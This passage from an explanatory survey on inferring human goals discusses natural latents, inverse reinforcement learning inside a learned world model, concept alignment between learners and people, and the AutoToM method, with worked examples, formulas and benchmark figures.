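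The theorem also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded result, compared with 1 bit for a single fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

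The guarantee can become weak when observations are less reliable. Suppose the fridge fails half the time and each crate gives the wrong impression 5 per cent of the time. One crate then leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the fridge, and the theorem guarantees only that the other agent's variable leaves at most 0.57 bits. With ten crates in each group instead of one, the limit falls below 0.001 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for this reason.

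They also acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. It may be missing in just the cases that make the pointers problem hard. If people can fake a smile, a smile doesn't determine whether a stranger is happy, so another agent's model of smiles needn't include the stranger's happiness. The theorem also requires both agents to divide what they see into the same observations and to make the same predictions about them. Someone with false beliefs about those observations won't meet the second requirement.

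A counterpart for one variable may not be enough to translate a goal either. Suppose someone thinks a ghost causes both the creaking on her stairs and a cold draught, and that either one shows the ghost is there. If she predicts both correctly, a learner that can explain why the two are connected must have a variable that determines when she thinks the ghost is present, such as whether a window is open. But her goal is for the ghost to be happy, and neither the creaking nor the draught shows whether it is.

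The theorem doesn't provide a translation, even when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### IRL inside a learned world model

If a learner's world model did contain the right variables, it could express a person's goals in terms of them. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, an essay written in a 2022 research programme under Wentworth, proposes a way to do this:

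1. Train a world model to predict observations. The model describes each moment with latent variables of its own.
2. Find the person whose goals matter, called the operator, inside this model, and estimate what policy they follow.
3. Infer a utility function from that policy. The function assigns a value to each sequence of the model's latent states.
4. Search for actions that the model predicts will lead to high utility.

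The model could also use psychology, neuroscience and information about other people to predict what the operator would do in hypothetical situations, so the learner would not be limited to recorded behaviour. For instance, it might predict whether the courier would close a roof over the city if she could. This would be evidence about whether she likes dry weather, which her recorded behaviour can't show. The prediction's accuracy would depend on how closely she resembles the people the model has learned from.

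In the third step, the weight of each utility function $U$ depends on its simplicity and on how well the operator pursues it:

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well under } U)}.$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $U$. Suppose the courier can be in any of 20 places, with two actions in each, and always takes the only best route to the shop. From a random starting place, only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) fixed policies does as well, so the formula multiplies the weight of "be at the shop" by about a million. If her utility is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well and the factor is 1. The zero function therefore gets more weight only if its description is more than 20 bits shorter.

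This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want. It makes the zero reward and the negative of the true reward less probable. But a utility function that gives her 1 for whatever choice she makes gets the same factor of a million. The learner can reject this function only for being more complex, but "do whatever someone planning a route to the shop would do" is not much longer than "be at the shop".

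How simple a goal is also depends on the variables in the world model. Suppose describing "the parcel is intact" in the model's variables takes 30 bits more than describing "the photo looks intact". The prior then favours the second goal by about a billion to one. The operator's choices could correct this only if they clearly showed that she cares about parcels rather than photos. The essay acknowledges that if the model's variables differ greatly from a person's, the method may prefer strange utility functions.

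The second step is at least as difficult. According to the essay, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations inside a neural network's world model. The search might also find something that looks more intelligent than a person and has simpler goals, such as a chess program or evolution. One reader objected that anyone who understood networks well enough to find agents inside them could probably find the operator's preferences without this mathematics. The researchers had tested the formula only on a very small example, for which they supplied short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments.

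### Supplied and learned concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, test whether a learner infers the wrong goal when a person has a simpler picture of the world, called a construal. In their simulated mazes, the blocks have notches that people can walk through, but a walker who doesn't notice the notches treats each block as solid. This resembles the false beliefs about dynamics discussed earlier, except that here the walker has simplified the world.

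In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one, but in two of the three mazes it could reach the pink goal only by using a notch. A learner that assumed the walker knew about the notches became confident that it preferred yellow, while a learner that considered both construals correctly inferred pink. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70 got this case right, and at least 98 got each of the three easier cases right.

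Rane and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{mismatch}.$$

The mismatch is the largest total difference between the true and the construed next-state probabilities for any action. If someone believes that an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 180 times the largest reward. But the values of any two policies differ by at most 20 times the largest reward, so the bound doesn't limit the loss in this case.

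The walkers in this experiment were simulated, so the researchers could check the inferred preference against the true one. But they supplied both construals by hand, and one of the two was always correct. They point out that real situations have many more features that a person might notice or ignore.

A language model could propose the variables instead. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this to answer questions about what characters in stories believe or want. The language model extracts the events and actions from a story and proposes a small model of the character's mind. It then suggests possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that connect the variables. The program combines these probabilities into a posterior, as in the inverse planning described earlier. If the posterior is too uncertain, it adds variables, such as a goal or a belief,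 or includes earlier events.

In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. The program then adds her action and her goal, because starting the bouquet is evidence of what she believes.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a version in which people specified the variables. Both versions used GPT-4o as their language model, so they also compared the method with GPT-4o answering directly.

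| Who chose the variables | Average over five benchmarks | MMToM-QA (very long stories) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| The language model | 80.9% | 75.5% |
| Nobody (GPT-4o answered directly) | 63.4% | 44.0% |

On average, the learned structure did almost as well as the supplied structure. But the program could only add variables from a short list taken from existing theories of decision-making, which made its task much easier. Current language models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so they may gain less from the added structure.

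The rule for choosing a model scores each one by the certainty of its answer, minus a small penalty for each variable. It doesn't check whether the model is right, so two models with the same number of variables get the same score if they are equally certain, even if one is wrong. A learner can easily be certain and wrong, as in the case of the courier who acts at random.

The percentages measure how often the program chose the answer the benchmark counts as correct. A story's author can decide what a character wants, so that answer may be the character's true goal. But the question lists the possible answers, so the program doesn't have to discover what the character's goal is about. The benchmarks also don't test whether the inferred goal predicts what the character would do if the world changed.
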